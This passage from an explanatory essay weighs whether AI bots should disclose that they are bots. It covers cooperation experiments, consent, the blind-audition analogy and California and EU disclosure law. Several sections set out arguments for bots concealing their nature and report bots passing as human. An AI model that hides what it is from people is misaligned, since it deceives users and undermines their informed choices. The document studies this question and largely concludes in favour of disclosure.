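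More surprisingly, the last column of the table shows that disclosure made no detectable difference to the number of drivers who wanted the work, even though it drove some drivers away. Most of those who dropped out may have been people who would have refused anyway. This fits another result in the appendix, that among drivers who responded, those who had heard the disclosure were 7.5 points more likely to want the load. Disclosure may therefore have lost the platform almost none of the drivers who would have wanted the work. A driver looking for work has a reason to listen to a bot that the recipient of a sales call may not have.

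The disclosure may have been unclear. In the sample recordings, the bot introduced itself as an AI customer service agent and then, in its next line, as "the dispatcher". Xu and colleagues found that drivers gave more information to a bot that sounded human, and they think this style works by building trust. But if the hesitations made some drivers doubt that they were talking to an AI, the style worked partly by undoing the disclosure.

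### Why the results differ

The ability to talk is probably part of the explanation, but not all of it. The selfish and cooperative versions of GPT-4 negotiated fluently and still did worse than humans, and the sales bot lost most of its customers during a conversation. Talking may help most when people learn something they need to know about how the machine will behave. S++ also answered defection with defection, but it couldn't tell players that it would.

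The machine's behaviour also matters, and unconditional cooperation seems to be a poor strategy. Harrell and Traeger's players exploited machines that always cooperated, and so did the Chinese students.

Repeated play with the same partner is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding the penalty. The Chinese students never knowingly met the same partner twice, yet they treated fair agents about as well as humans. The players in the 2019 experiment had at least 50 rounds with the same bot, and those who knew their partner was a bot still cooperated less. Repetition gives people a chance to correct a mistaken belief, but someone who starts by defecting against a bot that retaliates may only see it defect back.

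People may also be getting used to AI. Customers in the sales experiment who had more experience with AI minded disclosure less, and the experiments that found no penalty are recent and used students, who have probably used chatbots a great deal. But familiarity can't be enough by itself, because Dvorak and colleagues' participants reacted badly to ChatGPT when it was already famous. The newer experiments also differ from the older ones in the games, the countries and the machines, so we can't use them to separate a change in attitudes from a change in what the bots can do.

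## What does the finding mean for rules that make bots identify themselves?

A bot can lose some cooperation by disclosing that it is a bot, but that doesn't settle whether bots should be allowed to hide it. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues leave the question open. They argue that only the people a bot would deceive can decide whether the extra cooperation is worth it, and that those people can't make that decision separately in each conversation. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have settled much of the matter in favour of disclosure.

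### Consent to being deceived

The team suggests that people might accept bots passing as human if they knew that they cooperate less well with bots that identify themselves, and if they valued the lost cooperation enough. But a bot can't ask for permission at the start of a conversation, because asking would reveal that it is a bot. People would have to agree in advance on a policy that lets bots deceive them in some circumstances. Talal Rahwan told Intagliata, in *Bots Outperform Humans if They Impersonate Us*, that deceiving people without giving them such a choice would violate their autonomy and dignity.

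The argument overlooks that a company could ask each customer in advance, perhaps when they open an account, whether they mind dealing with bots that don't identify themselves. Asking then wouldn't reveal whether any later conversation was with a bot, and the company could still tell customers who objected every time they dealt with one. A general policy would bind the objectors too. Individual consent wouldn't work between strangers, though. For example, the restaurant staff who took Duplex's calls had no account with Google.

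Either kind of consent also weakens the gain in cooperation it is meant to protect, because people who have agreed to concealment know that any partner could be a bot. The players who cooperated most in the 2019 study had not been warned of that possibility.

A rough calculation shows how much of the gain might survive. It assumes that half of all partners are bots and that believing a partner is a bot lowers cooperation by ten points, whatever the partner really is. It also assumes that someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that their partner is a bot cooperates five points less.

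- If every bot discloses, cooperation falls by ten points with bots and not at all with humans, an average of five.
- If every bot conceals itself and people know that half of their partners are bots, cooperation falls by five points with everyone. The average is again five.

With concealment, the bots gain five points and the humans lose five. The gains and losses cancel out for any share of bots, as long as people's suspicions are accurate. If one partner in ten is a bot, the bot gains nine points and each of the nine humans loses one.

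There is some evidence that humans lose cooperation when they are suspected of being bots, since the 2019 players cooperated less with real people they took for bots. The assumption that cooperation falls in proportion to suspicion lacks such support. Dvorak and colleagues' participants behaved no worse when they were unsure whether a human or ChatGPT was deciding, and if that is typical, concealment would still raise cooperation overall. None of the experiments described here tested whether widespread concealment would make people doubt that their partners are human. Disclosure may also harm bystanders, since Harrell and Traeger's players cooperated less with a human after a game with a supposed bot.

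### The orchestra's screen

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare hiding a bot's identity to blind auditions, in which musicians play out of the jury's sight. Major orchestras adopted blind auditions mostly to reduce gender discrimination, and the team thinks they worked. They also help orchestras hire better players, whom a prejudiced jury might have rejected. The team argues that if people accept hiding a job candidate's identity, they may also accept not being told that they are dealing with a machine.

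Jurors in a blind audition can see the screen, so they know what information they lack, and nobody tells them that the woman behind it is a man. But the bots that did best in the 2019 study were falsely labeled as human. A notice that the partner may be either a human or a bot would be closer to the screen. Half of the students in the Chinese experiment received a similar notice.

The screen also hides something that has no bearing on how well a musician plays, whereas it can matter a good deal whether a partner is a bot. A customer with an unusual complaint may want to know whether anyone on the line has the authority to make an exception, and many people would be less patient and polite if they knew that nobody was there to appreciate it. The information did players little good in the 2019 game because S++ was at least as good as a human at sustaining cooperation, which can't be assumed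 of other bots.

The researchers see no need for people to be fairer to machines, so efficiency is the only argument for letting bots hide that they are bots. Blind hiring improves both fairness and efficiency, but a bot that passes as human may improve efficiency while undermining respect and dignity. The researchers call such bots "more ethically challenging than blind hiring" and ask how much efficiency people are willing to give up for those values, without proposing an amount.

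In *We may not cooperate with friendly machines*, a commentary in the same journal, Rovatsos (2019) asked whether AI systems should ever be allowed to hide their nature and lie to us "for our own benefit". Concealment is easiest to justify in this case, because the question assumes that the person deceived benefits. In a later comment on AI systems that bluff in strategic games, Rovatsos, a professor of artificial intelligence at Edinburgh, wrote that it is critical that human players know they can be bluffed. That comment was about bluffing, not hidden identity, but by the same test, hiding whether a partner is a bot would be more acceptable if everyone knew this was being hidden than if the bot fooled people who suspected nothing.

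Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, took a firmer line. He told el-Showk that he hoped people would by default have a right to know whether they are dealing with a bot, in most situations and at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He argued that contact with another person has benefits that are hard to measure and that developers who care mainly about efficiency can easily ignore. This is a fair criticism of the 2019 measure, because a cooperation rate does not measure the loss of those benefits.

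Rahwan said the team did not want to take a position on the ethics, but that "a blanket policy may not always be optimal for all objectives". This is close to the view that people have a default right to know, since a default can have exceptions. A default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to conceal a bot, which seems right because the company running the bot has the data on how well it works.

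### California's rules

California's first bot law, from 2018, is narrow. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), it applies to someone who uses a bot online with the intent to mislead a person about its artificial identity. The user must also intend to deceive that person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Someone who discloses the bot is not liable. The law normally wouldn't cover a help desk bot that answers a billing question without saying it is a bot, and it seems it wouldn't cover a phone call like the ones Duplex made either.

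An older rule covers machines that dial numbers and play recordings. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) explains that a live person must first say who is calling and ask whether the recipient consents to hear the recording. Asking for consent on each call works here because the caller is asking people to accept a machine, which is much easier than asking permission to deceive them.

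The state's companion chatbot law has a broader test. An operator must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. The law covers bots that can meet social needs but not customer service bots. Most of its requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

AB 1609, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026, fills much of that gap. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They may not represent a customer service chatbot as human. They must also clearly disclose that it is not human if a reasonable person is likely to be misled, whether or not the business intended this.

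These businesses must also let customers ask for a human during business hours. They must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to offer a specific appointment within one business day. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. It exempts some businesses, including hospitals when they communicate about health care. The act sets no starting date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California laws signed in 2026.

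### The European rule

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, goes further. Companies that provide AI systems must design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the start of the first interaction. The duty applies regardless of intent, company size or whether the bot is selling anything. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower).

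The Act makes an exception where the AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) says the exception should apply only where there is "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant for professional developers qualifies, as does a computer-controlled character in a single-player video game. A help desk chatbot does not qualify if customers may take its replies for a human's. People's knowledge that chatbots exist is not enough, because they may still fail to recognise one.

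Under the guidelines, a company also can't rely on its terms and conditions, on calling the bot an "assistant", or on a general statement that its website uses AI. One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but riskier uses such as complaints handling and financial advice are likely to need reminders. The bot must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks. An AI agent that makes bookings must identify itself and the person it is acting for, so a Duplex call to a European restaurant would now need to begin with that information.

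The European rule therefore doesn't allow companies to hide whether a customer is dealing with a human or a bot. A notice that "your partner may be a human or a bot" is too general, even if every customer has agreed to it. Research is an exception. The Commission gives the example of a study of whether people can tell a spoken AI from a human, and an experiment like the 2019 one would probably qualify too.

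The Commission says Article 50(1) is meant to help people make informed decisions, avoid relying too heavily on AI and adjust their trust accordingly. Some loss of cooperation may therefore mean the rule is working, since people who trust an unreliable bot less after disclosure are better off. But the 2019 result is troubling because people cooperated less with a bot that would have rewarded their cooperation.

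### Who pays at the help desk

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues give the example of a help desk customer who waits for a human. Unlike a player in a prisoner's dilemma, this customer has nothing to gain by exploiting the bot, so the ten-point penalty is a poor guide to how many customers would wait. Customers care mostly about how long it takes to solve their problem.

Suppose the bot needs 3 minutes and solves a share p of problems. Reaching a human means 10 minutes in a queue and 5 minutes of conversation, and customers whom the bot fails have to join the same queue. Going straight to a human takes 15 minutes. Trying the bot first takes, on average,

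3 + (1 − p) × 15 minutes

The bot saves the customer time if p is more than one fifth. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate where the customer's interests differ from the company's.

| Problems the bot solves | Customer's time if bot goes first | Customer gains or loses | Company saves in staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7.5 minutes | Gains 7.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 20% | 15 minutes | Neither | 1 minute |
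| 10% | 16.5 minutes | Loses 1.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |

If the bot is good, a customer who insists on a human bears most of the loss, and everyone behind them in the queue also waits longer. If the bot is bad, insisting on a human is the right decision. The company saves staff time in every row of the table, so it has a reason to keep customers with the bot even when that wastes their time. A bot that never passed the customers it failed to help on to a human would be even worse for customers and might save the company even more staff time.

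Disclosure doesn't tell customers how good the bot is, so they will judge it by their experience with other bots, which has often been poor. The Assembly committee cites an Ipsos paper in which 35% of respondents said chatbots solve their problems effectively and 88% preferred to talk to a human. A company with a much better bot than average will, by disclosing, lose some customers who would have been happy with it, which is the strongest practical argument against disclosure.

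The 2019 experiment provides evidence that lost cooperation can harm people as well as bots, since players who cooperated more also tended to earn more, but its game pays both sides for cooperating. On the sales calls, the undisclosed bot's extra sales were plainly good for the company, but we can't tell from sales figures whether the extra buyers were better off. The argument that concealment may serve only the bot's owner is a good one, but so far it rests mainly on incentives.

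### Choosing among the options

The table applies the rules to a help desk bot that customers could mistake for a human. The California column covers large businesses once AB 1609 takes effect. The entries on cost come from different kinds of experiment, so they can be ranked only roughly.

| What the bot does | Likely cost in cooperation | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be human | None while people believe it | Illegal | Illegal |
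| Says nothing | Probably small while people don't suspect a bot | Illegal | Illegal |
| Discloses late | Smaller than for early disclosure on sales calls | Illegal | Probably illegal |
| Discloses at the start | From about four-fifths of sales to no detectable loss of interested truck drivers | Legal | Legal only if customers can also reach a human |
| Discloses at the start and offers a human | Untested | Legal | Legal |

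Late disclosure is probably illegal in California. AB 1609 sets no deadline, but a customer who is likely to be misled for most of a conversation has hardly received a clear disclosure. Under these laws, smaller businesses there can still use help-desk bots without disclosing them, provided they don't break the 2018 law's rule on intent.

Most companies now have to decide how their bots should disclose what they are. A human-sounding voice roughly halved the loss of responses among the truck drivers. European law does not forbid such a voice, but the Commission does not accept potentially misleading human-like features as a substitute for a clear statement. It might work better for the bot to say, along with the disclosure, what it can do and how to reach a person. Anwar and Georgalos's players cooperated far more with an AI that could explain how it would behave. A customer also risks little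 by trying a bot they can leave after three minutes.

An easy way to leave the bot could instead send nearly everyone to the queue for a person. The Senate committee quotes a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Of that group, 16%, or about 13% of everyone surveyed, said they would wait 11 minutes or more. Survey answers may differ from what people do on the phone, but the length of the queue probably matters a great deal. A business that takes the full 15 minutes allowed in California may keep most customers with its bot, including some whom the bot can't help.

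Telling customers at the start that they are talking to a bot, and giving them a quick route to a human, still looks like the best policy for help desks. Customers can use a good bot and leave a bad one, and the company has a reason to improve its bot because it can no longer keep customers by hiding that they are talking to one.
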